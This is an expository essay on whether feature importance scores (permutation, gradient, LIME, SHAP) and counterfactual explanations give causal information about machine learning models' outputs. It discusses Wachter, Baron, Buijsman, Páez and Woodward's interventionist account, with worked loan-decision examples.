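# Feature importance scores as counterfactual explanations of machine learning models

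## Feature importance scores, counterfactuals and explanations

A feature importance score measures how much one input, or feature, contributed to a machine learning model's output. In a model that helps a bank decide on loans, the features might be an applicant's income, savings and debt; in a model that labels photographs, they are the pixels. These scores became popular because the most accurate models tend to be large, and nobody can tell from their millions of parameters what any one feature does.

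People often interpret feature importance scores in two steps, both of which are open to dispute. First, they take a high score for income, for example, to mean that a different income would have changed the model's output. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. Then they often treat that counterfactual as the reason why the model produced its output.

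For this purpose, a trained model is a function. According to *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023), an algorithm uses a large set of past cases to shape how the model turns inputs into outputs, and the model then turns new inputs into outputs in the same way. The loan model is a function f(income, savings, debt). The bank has fitted f to the records of earlier borrowers, and f now turns any applicant's three figures into one number, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay.

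The bank turns that probability into a decision by picking a threshold, such as 0.7, and lending to everyone above it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, stress that refusing credit is not the same as forecasting a default, and that a lender may accept a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. Two banks could use the same f with different thresholds, and one of them would lend to a person whom the other turns away. A change in income can also shift the probability a lot without changing the decision, or shift it slightly and reverse the decision.

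### Four kinds of score

Permutation importance needs a set of past borrowers whose outcomes the bank already knows. Shuffle the income column, so that each borrower gets some other borrower's income, leave the other columns in place, and see how much worse the model predicts. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, who trace the measure to Breiman's work on random forests in 2001, write it as a ratio:

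importance of income = (average error with income shuffled) ÷ (average error with income intact)

A value of 2 means that the model's error doubles when income is replaced with noise, and a value of 1 means that the error stays the same. The score is calculated for the model and the data set as a whole, not for individual applicants.

A gradient score, by contrast, is computed for one applicant. It is the slope of the output with respect to a feature, such as ∂f/∂income, at that applicant's own values. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the slope of the predicted probability to explain single classifications. Its sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how steeply. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*,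 computed the same derivative for every pixel of an image and interpreted large values as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the output most. Early work therefore already read gradients as counterfactuals, though strictly this reading covers only very small changes, so the slope at an income of £30,000 doesn't determine the value of f at £45,000.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, looks a little further around the input by sampling. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the input (a text with some words deleted, an image with some patches greyed out), run the model on each copy, and fit a simple model g to the results, with more weight on the copies that stay close to the original. In symbols, they choose the g that minimises

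L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f on the samples, πₓ is the weight for closeness to the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features in g. When g is linear, its coefficients are the scores. In one of their illustrations a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache get weights in favour, and the absence of fatigue gets a weight against.

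SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), takes the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output, and divides it among the features using Shapley's rule from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee gets credit for the change in profit that their presence makes, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might also be there. SHAP applies the same rule to features instead of employees.

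The trouble is that most models can't run with a feature missing. SHAP therefore fills the gap with values from a reference distribution, often the bank's past applicants, and averages the outputs. Write v(S) for the average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take replacement values. (Analysts can draw the replacements with or without regard to the features they keep, which is the difference between conditional and interventional scores.) For a model with only two features, income and savings, the Shapley formula is

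φ(income) = ½ [v(income) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(income, savings) − v(savings)]

φ(savings) = ½ [v(savings) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(income, savings) − v(income)]

The first bracket is the difference a feature makes when one knows nothing else about the applicant, and the second is the difference it makes when one already knows the other feature. With more features, the formula averages this difference over every order in which one could learn them.

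Some made-up numbers help. Let income and savings each be either low or high, let the four combinations be equally common among past applicants, and let f give these probabilities of repayment:

| | Low savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **High income** | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average output is 0.6. An applicant with low income and low savings gets 0.2. Someone who knew only that her income was low would expect 0.4, and someone who knew only that her savings were low would expect 0.5. Her scores are therefore

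φ(income) = ½ (0.4 − 0.6) + ½ (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.25

φ(savings) = ½ (0.5 − 0.6) + ½ (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.15

The two scores add up to −0.40, which is her output minus the average output. SHAP scores always add up to this difference. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee also show that, for a fixed definition of a missing feature, Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution.

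Completeness is appealing because the scores leave no remainder, but it constrains only their total. In the table, raising this applicant's savings would increase her output by 0.4, and raising her income would increase it by 0.6. Neither increase equals her score for that feature with the sign reversed, and it shouldn't be expected to, because the score also averages in comparisons that start from other people's incomes and savings.

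### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a different kind of explanation, with people's rights under European data protection law in mind. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered him one if his income had been £45,000. In general form, the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂, …; if they had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′, …, "and all other variables had remained constant", the model would have returned score p′.

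The condition that the other variables stay the same matters because, in life, a large rise in income tends to increase savings or reduce debt. The explanation changes only the entry for income. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model, and they describe its assumption that variables are independent as naive. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to the public, and that simple counterfactuals are useful without them.

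Any number of altered inputs would produce a different output, so one needs a way to choose. They look for the nearest. Given the applicant's actual input x and a target output y′, they search for the input x′ that makes this sum small:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes outputs that miss the target, and d is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For d, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

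The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals a search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. When they measured distance in raw squared units and held race to its two permitted values, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student could have. With the rescaled distance, it left grade averages unchanged and altered the exam score instead, from 39 to 34 for one student. For the two Black students among the five whose results they print, it also changed race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. It never changed the race of a white student. They therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged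 is no evidence that the attribute didn't matter.

Many later methods are variations on this search. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, list the usual extra requirements, such as that the altered input should resemble real data and should not lower a person's age.

A counterfactual explanation specifies a change and its result, while a feature importance score gives a weight without specifying a change. For the applicant in the table, either more income or more savings would be enough to get the loan at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, only more income would be enough. At 0.9, she would be refused even with both. Her SHAP scores are −0.25 and −0.15 in all three cases, because SHAP divides up the probability without using the threshold.

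Computing the scores for the decision itself, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, helps less than one might hope. Our applicant's income and savings each score −0.375 if the bank approves anyone with high income or high savings, and −0.125 if it requires both. The two scores are equal under either rule, and only someone who already knew the rule could tell from their size whether changing one feature would be enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point with a refusal where income and loan amount have the largest weights, but changing one of them might be enough, both changes might be needed, or even both might fail. They add, fairly, that this is not a criticism of the scores, which were not designed to explain decisions.

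Counterfactual explanations are also incomplete. White and d'Avila Garcez give the hypothetical example of a Mr Jones, who would have got a bank loan if his salary had been $35,000. The bank might also have lent to him at $34,000 if he had enrolled on an MBA, and the explanation doesn't show which of his circumstances mattered most.

### One output, the whole model, or the world

Three people interested in the loan model might all ask which features were important but mean different things. The refused applicant wants to know why the model gave her this output. An auditor wants to know what the model depends on across all applicants. An economist wants to know why people fail to repay.

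Gradient, LIME and SHAP scores mainly explain single outputs to the applicant, while permutation importance is closer to what the auditor needs. The two kinds of score aren't interchangeable. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise points inside a triangle. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole data set, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them. Still, a few explanations of single outputs can be enough to make an auditor distrust a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found high weights on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always in the atheism group.

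The economist, by contrast, is studying borrowers, and the model is only a tool. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), methods in this field by default explain the model rather than the world. One reason is that several models can predict repayment about equally well while relying on different features, as Fisher and colleagues emphasise, so a feature's importance in one model need not be a fact about repayment. Another is that good predictors needn't be causes. The number of reminder letters a bank has sent would predict default very well, but the letters follow from missed payments, and sending fewer wouldn't prevent any defaults. *FADO* (2026) defines a feature as predictive if it has a high SHAP score (in the version for models built from decision trees), and as causal if changing it would change the outcome on average. Under these definitions, a consequence of the outcome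 can be predictive without being causal.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the differences exact by defining when a feature is *un*important in each sense. Savings, for example, are irrelevant to the function if f gives the same output whatever value is entered for them. They are statistically irrelevant, given the other features, if they carry no information about repayment beyond what income and debt already provide. They are causally irrelevant if setting people's savings to different levels would not change the distribution of repayment. A feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another. Where savings track income closely, they may add nothing to a forecast that already includes income, yet a given model's output may still depend heavily on them. Neither fact establishes whether a gift of £5,000 would make a borrower more likely to repay.

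The word "counterfactual" has the same ambiguity. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares its use in explainable AI with its use in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of things such as medicines and policies. In both fields a counterfactual is an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Causal inference fixes the "if" (suppose this patient had not taken the drug) and tries to estimate the "then", whereas explainable AI fixes the "then" (suppose the model had approved the loan) and looks for an "if" that would produce it. The larger difference is in what the statements are about. In the paper's recruitment example, whether race affects a candidate's chance of an interview is a question about employers and candidates. An explainable AI counterfactual might be that the model would have moved a candidate from "rejected"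 to "invited" if her résumé had mentioned Python. This is a fact about the model, and it could be true even if no employer cared about Python.

This difference makes the counterfactuals of explainable AI much easier to check, because one can change the entry and run the model again. In causal inference, no one can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without the drug, so researchers have to rely on averages over groups and on assumptions that the data cannot fully test.

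Shmueli and colleagues classify counterfactuals in explainable AI under "correlation", which is right about where the model's patterns come from but could mislead. A model learns correlations from its data, and a link between savings and repayment in that data may not reflect a causal relation among borrowers. But the link between the value entered in the savings field and the program's output is causal in the ordinary sense. Baron distinguishes these two links from each other and from the question of what the applicant can change.

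To "change the entry" is to intervene, which means setting a variable to a chosen value while leaving the causes of the other variables alone. White and d'Avila Garcez set out a stricter definition of an intervention by the philosopher James Woodward, who uses it to define a cause. In his version, an intervention to test whether X affects Y works like a switch attached to X. When the switch is on, it alone determines X, in place of X's usual causes. The switch can affect Y only through X, and it must not change how Y depends on causes that are not on the path from X to Y.

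Typing 45,000 into the income field fits this description well, because the entry no longer depends on the applicant's actual salary and affects the output only through that field. A pay rise is an intervention on the applicant's life. It may also change her savings and debt, and the model would then receive three new figures instead of one. Chen and colleagues point out that when people describe SHAP scores as interventional, they mean interventions on the model's inputs, not on the real-world quantities those inputs represent.

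Shmueli and colleagues also state that LIME and SHAP, which explain a numerical output, do not provide a counterfactual. This is correct about the form of the explanations, since a list of feature importance scores contains no if-then statements. But it leaves open whether someone could use the scores to work out what would change the model's output, and whether knowing that would tell them why the output occurred.

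## The philosophical case that scores give causal information

The best argument that counterfactuals and feature importance scores explain a model's outputs is that both give causal information. People usually explain why something happened by naming a cause. On a leading philosophical account, a cause is something one could change and thereby change the effect. Anyone who can run a model can change its inputs and see what happens to the output, and a counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a change. If feature importance scores summarise many such results, they give causal information too.

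Baron makes this argument about counterfactual explanations. Baron says philosophers generally accept that someone understands why p only if they have a true belief that a particular q caused p, though they disagree about whether this condition is also sufficient. An explanation that merely satisfies someone doesn't meet it. An applicant may feel that she understands her refusal because the explanation is familiar or gives her a plan of action, but still be wrong about what caused it.

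"Cause" is also a safer word than "reason". On one view, giving someone's reasons for a decision means showing what made it seem good to them, which assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that opaque models don't meet this condition, and that explainable AI methods are better described as offering causal explanations.

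### Woodward's test

Under Woodward's definition, slightly simplified, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or its probability distribution) while all other variables in the set are held fixed.

The last clause matters when the variables act on each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X affects Y directly and also through a third variable Z, and the two effects cancel exactly. Changing X alone never alters Y, but X still counts as a direct cause because changing it does alter Y when a separate intervention holds Z fixed. A fixed loan model suits Woodward's test unusually well. This complication doesn't arise with the entries on a loan form, since typing in one field leaves the others alone, and there are no hidden influences on the output to worry about,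 since the model responds only to its inputs.

The encyclopedia's definition fixes the other variables "at some value", whereas Baron fixes them at their actual values, and the difference matters for scores. In the invented loan model, high savings lift people with low incomes from 0.2 to 0.6, but everyone with a high income gets 0.8. On Baron's version, the savings of an applicant with high income and high savings did not cause her output. On the encyclopedia's version, savings are a direct cause in this model because they matter for people with low incomes. Baron's version suits an applicant who wants to know why she got her output, and the encyclopedia's suits an auditor who wants to know what the model depends on.

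Baron chooses Woodward's theory over David Lewis's, which people often cite as a motivation for counterfactual explanations. Lewis judged a counterfactual by the most similar possible world in which its "if" part is true, and held that the right kind of counterfactual dependence is enough for causation. He had to say which kind because many true counterfactuals aren't causal. If a diamond's molecules were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard, but the lattice constitutes the hardness and doesn't cause it. Similarly, someone who had not written "a" would not have written "party", but writing the letter didn't cause them to write the word. Lewis therefore admitted only counterfactuals about independent events and set strict rules for which worlds count as similar. According to Baron, philosophers generally agree that even counterfactuals that meet these restrictions are not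 always causal. Baron argues that Woodward's account avoids the known counterexamples.

Those counterexamples seem remote from a loan model, in which entering a figure and getting an output are plainly separate events. The choice of theory matters more because it affects how far a counterfactual can be from the actual case. Suppose the applicant owes 200,000. On a simple reading of Lewis, we consider the most similar case in which she owes a different amount, perhaps 199,000, and there the bank still refuses her. Under Woodward's test, we consider whether any change to her debt, however large, would have changed the output, including removing the debt entirely.

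Lewis hoped to reduce causation to something else. Woodward's account can't do this, because it defines an intervention in terms of causes. This hardly matters for testing a model, because typing into an input field clearly sets its value.

### Sara, Alex and the causes that go missing

Baron's main example is Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000, has savings of 20,000 and owes 200,000. A bank's model returns an output that disqualifies her for a loan. When she asks why, the bank tells her the smallest changes that would have qualified her: 4,000 more income, 4,000 more savings, or being six years younger. Sara naturally infers that her income, savings and age caused the result. By Woodward's test she is right, because changing any one of these, with everything else at its actual value, flips the output.

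Sara's inference was correct, but the bank might want to promise that such inferences will always be correct. Baron describes two possible promises. Basic causal certification guarantees that the information a method provides about causes is always genuine. Complete causal certification guarantees that this information always covers all the causes.

Counterfactual explanations qualify for basic certification, even though few of them change only one feature and many change twenty or more. In a second version of the example, Sara would have succeeded with 4,000 more income *and* a spouse, or with 4,000 more savings *and* 20,000 less debt, or if she had been six years younger *and* lived in Carlton. Higher income alone would not have been enough. Baron treats income and marital status as a single variable with two components. Intervening on that variable while holding the rest fixed flips the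 output, so the pair is a cause, and income and marital status are each "part of a cause". In general, x is part of a cause of y when x alone is not a cause of y but x together with some other factors is. One can always combine the changed features in this way, so every true counterfactual explanation identifies a cause.

Taken literally, the definition of a part is too broad. Suppose the form also asks for shoe size, which the model ignores. Changing both shoe size and income will flip the output if the change to income is large enough, so shoe size would count as part of a cause. The definition must also require that the change would not have worked without that part. The usual counterfactual explanations satisfy this condition because they report the nearest input that gives the other output. If that input included an unnecessary change to shoe size, undoing it would produce a closer input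 that still flips the output, so the first input would not have been the nearest. The condition is no longer guaranteed when the search must also return inputs that resemble real data, since it may then change one feature only because that feature usually varies with another.

The same preference for near inputs prevents complete certification. Suppose only two alternative inputs would flip a model's output for an applicant, one that changes X₁ slightly and one that changes X₂ a lot. Both features pass Woodward's test, but the search returns only the nearer input, so the explanation leaves out X₂. In Sara's case, a debt of zero might have got her the loan, which would make her debt a cause of the refusal even though it isn't on the bank's list.

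Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better one. For the last purpose, Sara loses little if her explanation leaves out a debt she could never pay off. But an omission can matter when someone wants to contest a decision, as Baron shows with a second applicant, Alex. His bank asks for race along with the usual details, and he suspects that race caused his refusal. Suppose he is right, but the bank has designed its distance measure so that any change of race counts as further away than any change of income, savings or debt that would also flip the output. Every counterfactual that Alex receives will then be true, but will mention his finances and never his race.

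This can happen even when a bank is honest, because many methods search only for changes that a person could feasibly make, which excludes race. Baron's argument supports Wachter and colleagues' warning about unchanged attributes, and explains why no honest choice of distance measure removes the problem. The problem is worse when race is only part of a cause. Changing Alex's race alone might do nothing, while changing his race and income together would get him the loan. To be sure that race played no part, he would need to know about every combination of changes.

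Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would come from applying Woodward's test to every feature and every group of features. It might list X₁ as a cause on its own, X₂ and X₃ as parts of one cause, and X₄, X₅ and X₆ as parts of another, with no other causes. Since this list could be very long, Baron suggests a searchable database. The second list would contain ordinary counterfactual explanations, for people who want practical advice. Baron would treat inputs that depend on one another, such as income, debt and the ratio between them, as one variable.

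The first list may take too much computation to produce. Sara's six features form 63 possible groups, and twenty features form more than a million, each with many combinations of values to try. Baron acknowledges that someone would have to show that the calculation is feasible. He is now working on interventionist methods in a project described in the University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Narrower questions are easier to answer. For example, an auditor can check whether race alone made a difference to Alex by changing the race entry, leaving the rest as they are, and running the model again.

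### Analysis: what a score implies about dependence

Baron applies Woodward's test to counterfactual explanations and not to feature importance scores. The extension takes only a few steps, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, supply the first of them. They treat the values that someone plugs into an algorithm, as distinct from a person's true features, as causes of its output. One can then write the average output v(S) from the Shapley formula as the result of an intervention:

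v(S) = E[f(xₛ, R)] = E[f | do(Xₛ = xₛ)]

where xₛ stands for the applicant's values of the features in S, R for replacement values of the rest, drawn without regard to xₛ, and E for "average", while "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks values that someone has set and not merely observed. Interventional SHAP scores use exactly this v. Each difference in the Shapley formula therefore compares the results of two interventions on the model's inputs, and the score is an average of these comparisons. Janzing and colleagues point out that one can do all this without knowing how income and savings influence each other in life. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) goes the other way and builds those influences into the scores, which then no longer concern the model alone.)

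A non-zero interventional score therefore implies that the model's output depends on the feature. If the model gave the same output whatever one entered for savings, adding savings to a group S would never change v(S). Every difference in the formula would be zero, and so would the score. So when the score is not zero, changing savings must change the output for some values of the other features, which is what the encyclopedia's version of Woodward's test requires.

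Baron's version is stricter, and a non-zero score doesn't guarantee it. Take the applicant with high income and high savings, in the model where savings matter only to people with low incomes. Her score for savings is

φ(savings) = ½ (0.7 − 0.6) + ½ (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.05

even though no change to her savings would affect her output. The first bracket averages over people with both levels of income, and the 0.05 comes entirely from those with low incomes. Only the second bracket holds income at her own level, and it is zero. Someone who told her that her savings had helped her would be wrong about her case, though right that the model uses savings.

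A zero score implies even less. Suppose a lender offers small emergency loans, and its model has learned that people who are well off in every respect but still apply are often in trouble. Let the four combinations again be equally common, with these invented probabilities of repayment:

| | Low savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **High income** | 0.8 | 0.6 |

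An applicant with high income and high savings gets 0.6, which is also the average. Her score for savings is

φ(savings) = ½ (0.7 − 0.6) + ½ (0.6 − 0.7) = 0

and her score for income is zero by the same sum. Yet lowering either one would raise her output to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender refuses her, both features are causes of the refusal by Baron's version of the test, and both scores are zero. High savings count in favour of someone whose income is unknown and against someone whose income is high, and the two effects cancel in the average.

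Alex would therefore learn from a non-zero interventional score for race that the model uses race somewhere, but a score of zero should not reassure him that it doesn't. In Baron's terms, these scores merit basic certification if people read them as "the model depends on this feature" but not if they read them as "this feature caused my output". They do not merit complete certification on either reading.

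Even the first guarantee is limited. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that interventional methods run the model on inputs unlike its data, so the feature may matter only at combinations of values that hardly ever occur. The guarantee also doesn't extend to conditional scores. Janzing and colleagues prove that a conditional score can be non-zero for a feature the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

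A non-zero gradient for a feature means that a small change in that feature alone, from the applicant's own values, would change her probability. It therefore meets Baron's version for the probability, though not necessarily for the decision. A zero gradient doesn't show what a larger change would do. A permutation importance other than 1 shows that shuffling the feature changed at least one output, so the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. LIME's coefficients describe only the approximation g, so a non-zero coefficient alone proves neither kind of dependence.

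### Whether naming a cause is enough

Suppose that a score or a counterfactual does identify a cause correctly. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that something is still missing. Woodward has a theory of explanation as well as a definition of cause, and the theory requires a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect. Buijsman adapts it to an algorithm b as follows. An explanation of the output for input x₁ is a rule G that comes within a chosen margin ε of the algorithm's output, both for x₁ and for at least one input x₂ that has a different output:

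G(x₁) = b(x₁) ± ε and G(x₂) = b(x₂) ± ε, where b(x₁) ≠ b(x₂)

Counterfactual explanations supply x₁, x₂ and their outputs, but no G. Buijsman illustrates the difference this makes with a baseball that breaks a window. Buijsman thinks "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" works as an explanation only because the listener fills in a rule, that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had had a much larger mass, because the ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching it. This second counterfactual has the same form and is just as true, but it explains nothing to a listener who doesn't think of gravity.

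People who receive counterfactuals about a loan rely on guesses about how the model treats other inputs. An applicant who hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will assume that £50,000 would have been enough too, but she could be wrong if the model is non-linear. Buijsman mentions an image classifier that labels a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labels the same picture correctly if the shovel is red or blue. The counterfactual is true and changes the picture very little, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to yellow objects of a certain shape, to the amount of yellow in the picture, or to something else.

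By this standard, pointing to important features is only a first step towards an explanation. A map of important pixels shows where the classifier is sensitive, but not how its output varies with the content of those pixels. Buijsman still thinks such maps are useful, because they can prompt someone to find the rule. For example, a classifier for tench, a kind of fish, kept relying on fingers, probably because anglers prize tench and the photographs nearly always showed someone holding one.

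Buijsman's second complaint is that an explanation should show why a model gave one output rather than another, but users of SHAP and LIME can't choose the output used for comparison. Buijsman credits this point to Watson and Floridi. Their paper *The Explanation Game* (2021) also builds on Woodward's interventions, and models explanation as a formal game in which one player asks for an explanation and another tries to provide it. Watson and Floridi observe that SHAP and LIME usually take the model's average output as the comparison. For the applicant who got 0.2 and needed 0.7, the scores divide up the gap between 0.2 and the average of 0.6, but she asked about the gap between 0.2 and 0.7.

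Buijsman's first complaint applies to some scores more than others. LIME produces a generalisation, the simple model g, which meets Buijsman's definition whenever it is accurate enough at the original input and at one altered input with a different output. But users usually see only a list of coefficients, which falls short of the definition. A gradient also gives a rule, but only for small changes. SHAP scores don't give a rule, because they compare knowing a feature with not knowing it, and "unknown" isn't a value that anybody could enter on the form. The scores therefore don't determine what the model would return for a particular different income.

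A generalisation can also be accurate but useless, since the model itself is a perfectly accurate G and handing it over would explain nothing. Buijsman therefore adds an account of depth, on which better explanations tend to use more abstract variables. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the object was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the object was scarlet", because it also covers other shades of red. Similarly, "the picture is mostly yellow" is better than a list of yellow pixels. But variables can be too abstract. "It pecked because of something stimulating" is a worse explanation if "something stimulating" covers red objects, food, a tickle on the chin and an electrical signal to the brain. On this account, scores for single pixels would be shallow even if they came with a rule.

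Baron and Buijsman disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Baron holds that counterfactual explanations give causal information, but accepts that, for Woodward, causation is necessary for explanation and not sufficient. Buijsman denies that causal information is enough for explanation.

### If a model is a mathematical object

All of this assumes that a model's inputs cause its outputs. Buijsman's earlier paper made the same assumption, but *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that it is, strictly speaking, false. One reason is that a trained model approximates a mathematical function, and people who want an explanation of the model want to understand how that function behaves. The other is that a model is software, and recent philosophical accounts treat software as an abstract specification that many machines could carry out, not as what happens in any one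 machine. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so the number 4, for example, doesn't cause its square to be 16.

Buijsman gives up the claim that a model's input causes its output, but still holds that the output depends on the input. Even for an abstract function, it makes sense to say that the output would have been different if the input had been. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions on an intervention and finds that a change of input meets the revised conditions. The mathematical tools of causal modelling therefore remain usable.

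Causation gives explanations a direction that a mathematical equation lacks. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length doesn't explain the height, even though one can calculate either from the other. Some philosophers reply that an input fixes the output, whereas many inputs could lie behind the same output, so only the first dependence is definite. Buijsman answers that counterfactual search removes this difference, because once one chooses a distance measure, the search returns a single nearest input for the desired output. "If the output had been approval, the income would have been £45,000" then seems as good as the reverse.

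Buijsman derives the direction from the order of execution. Any computer that runs the model has to take in the input before it computes the output, and overwriting the output would not change the input. This is plausible, but it takes the direction from the causal order of events in physical machines, as Buijsman acknowledges. The account therefore still relies on causation, though in the computer rather than in the model.

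If Buijsman is right, Baron's conclusion needs rewording. Counterfactual explanations would give information about dependence rather than causes, so they would no longer meet the condition that understanding why requires a true belief about a cause. They would also need support from a theory of mathematical explanation. Buijsman uses an account of counterfactuals in mathematics that Baron himself published with Mark Colyvan and David Ripley in 2020.

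The practical results would not change, since the same tests on the same inputs would give the same outputs. The bank's distance measure would still hide race from Alex, the model could still depend on a feature that scores zero, and a single counterfactual would still lack a rule.

Sara may be asking about an event rather than a function. On a certain day, a bank's computer processed her form and returned a refusal, and the figures on her form were among the causes. Buijsman allows that running a model involves causal processes, and that the answers for the machine and for the abstract model agree as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works. When they disagree, the causal answer is the one that matters to her. If the bank's program read her income of 60,000 as 60, that error is part of why she was refused, and studying the function would never reveal it.

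## Páez's objection and the replies to it

The philosopher Andrés Páez accepts that a counterfactual or a feature importance score can tell people what caused a model's output, but he denies that knowing this lets them understand why the model produced it. In *Axe the X in XAI* (2024), he argues that researchers should stop looking for a definition of "explanation" and talk about understandable AI instead of explainable AI (XAI).

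His case against counterfactual explanations comes down to five steps:

1. To reason about what would have happened, one needs a space of possibilities, and only laws with background conditions, or a fully specified causal model, can define one.
2. Current counterfactual methods have neither. Many of them change one input and hold the rest fixed, as if the inputs were causally independent, which in the world they usually aren't.
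3. So these methods don't produce genuine counterfactuals.
4. Understanding why an output changed also requires a grasp of the logical and causal connections among the features, and between the features and the output.
5. The methods don't supply those connections, so they tell people how to change the output but not why it changes.

Páez makes a similar argument against saliency maps, which mark the important pixels in an image, and against methods such as LIME. He argues that users of these methods learn which features were relevant but not why.

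An ordinary counterfactual illustrates step 1. Suppose someone says that a borrower would have repaid if she had earned more. Whether that is true depends on what else would have been different, since she might have saved more or taken out a larger mortgage. A causal model of household finances would show which to expect. Citing Beckers's *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), Páez adds that one also has to know which factors must be left alone.

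Steps 1 to 3 are reasons to doubt that the counterfactuals are genuine. Steps 4 and 5 would apply even if they were genuine, because a person can know that a counterfactual is true without seeing why.

### Knowing a cause and understanding it

Páez borrows an example from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt. A student can know that global warming happens because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has increased, but she doesn't understand the warming unless she also grasps how the increase leads to it. For that she needs a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

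An earlier paper, Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, has a similar example and points out that such a person can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

Páez uses questions like these to test understanding. He takes from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski the idea that understanding is an ability to use what one knows, especially to work out correctly what would have happened if things had been different. One can test this ability by asking what-if questions and marking the answers, without guessing at what is in a person's head. A loan applicant who has only her SHAP scores would do badly. She can name two causes of her low output, as the student can name carbon dioxide, but she can't say what the model would return if her income were high. Páez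 also cites user studies in which saliency maps and counterfactuals did little to help people predict a system's outputs.

Baron treats a true belief about a cause as necessary for understanding why something happened. Páez thinks such a belief isn't sufficient, and also that what gives a person understanding needn't be strictly true. The second claim grew out of a dispute about neural networks.

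### Whether a full description would explain

A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected units, multiplying them by weights learned in training. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that such networks are already explainable by the same standards as anything else in science.

Erasmus and colleagues start from Carl Hempel's account, in which explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. The deduction still works if we replace the law with many smaller laws that jointly entail it. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but can't stop it from being an explanation. They call this the indefeasibility thesis, and they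 extend it to explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. For an image classifier, an explanation in Hempel's style deduces the label from every weight and connection, the pixel values, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class.

Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since something produced every output. Erasmus and colleagues themselves reject that reading, because it has little to do with what people want when they ask for explainable AI. Páez thinks the thesis is false if an explanation must be a true account that someone could give, because nobody can give one for an opaque network. He says people can't relate the weights to the original features, because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, and they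 can't verify which weights produced the output. He adds that a list of weights isn't a law, since Hempel required laws to be general and excluded mere summaries of particular facts.

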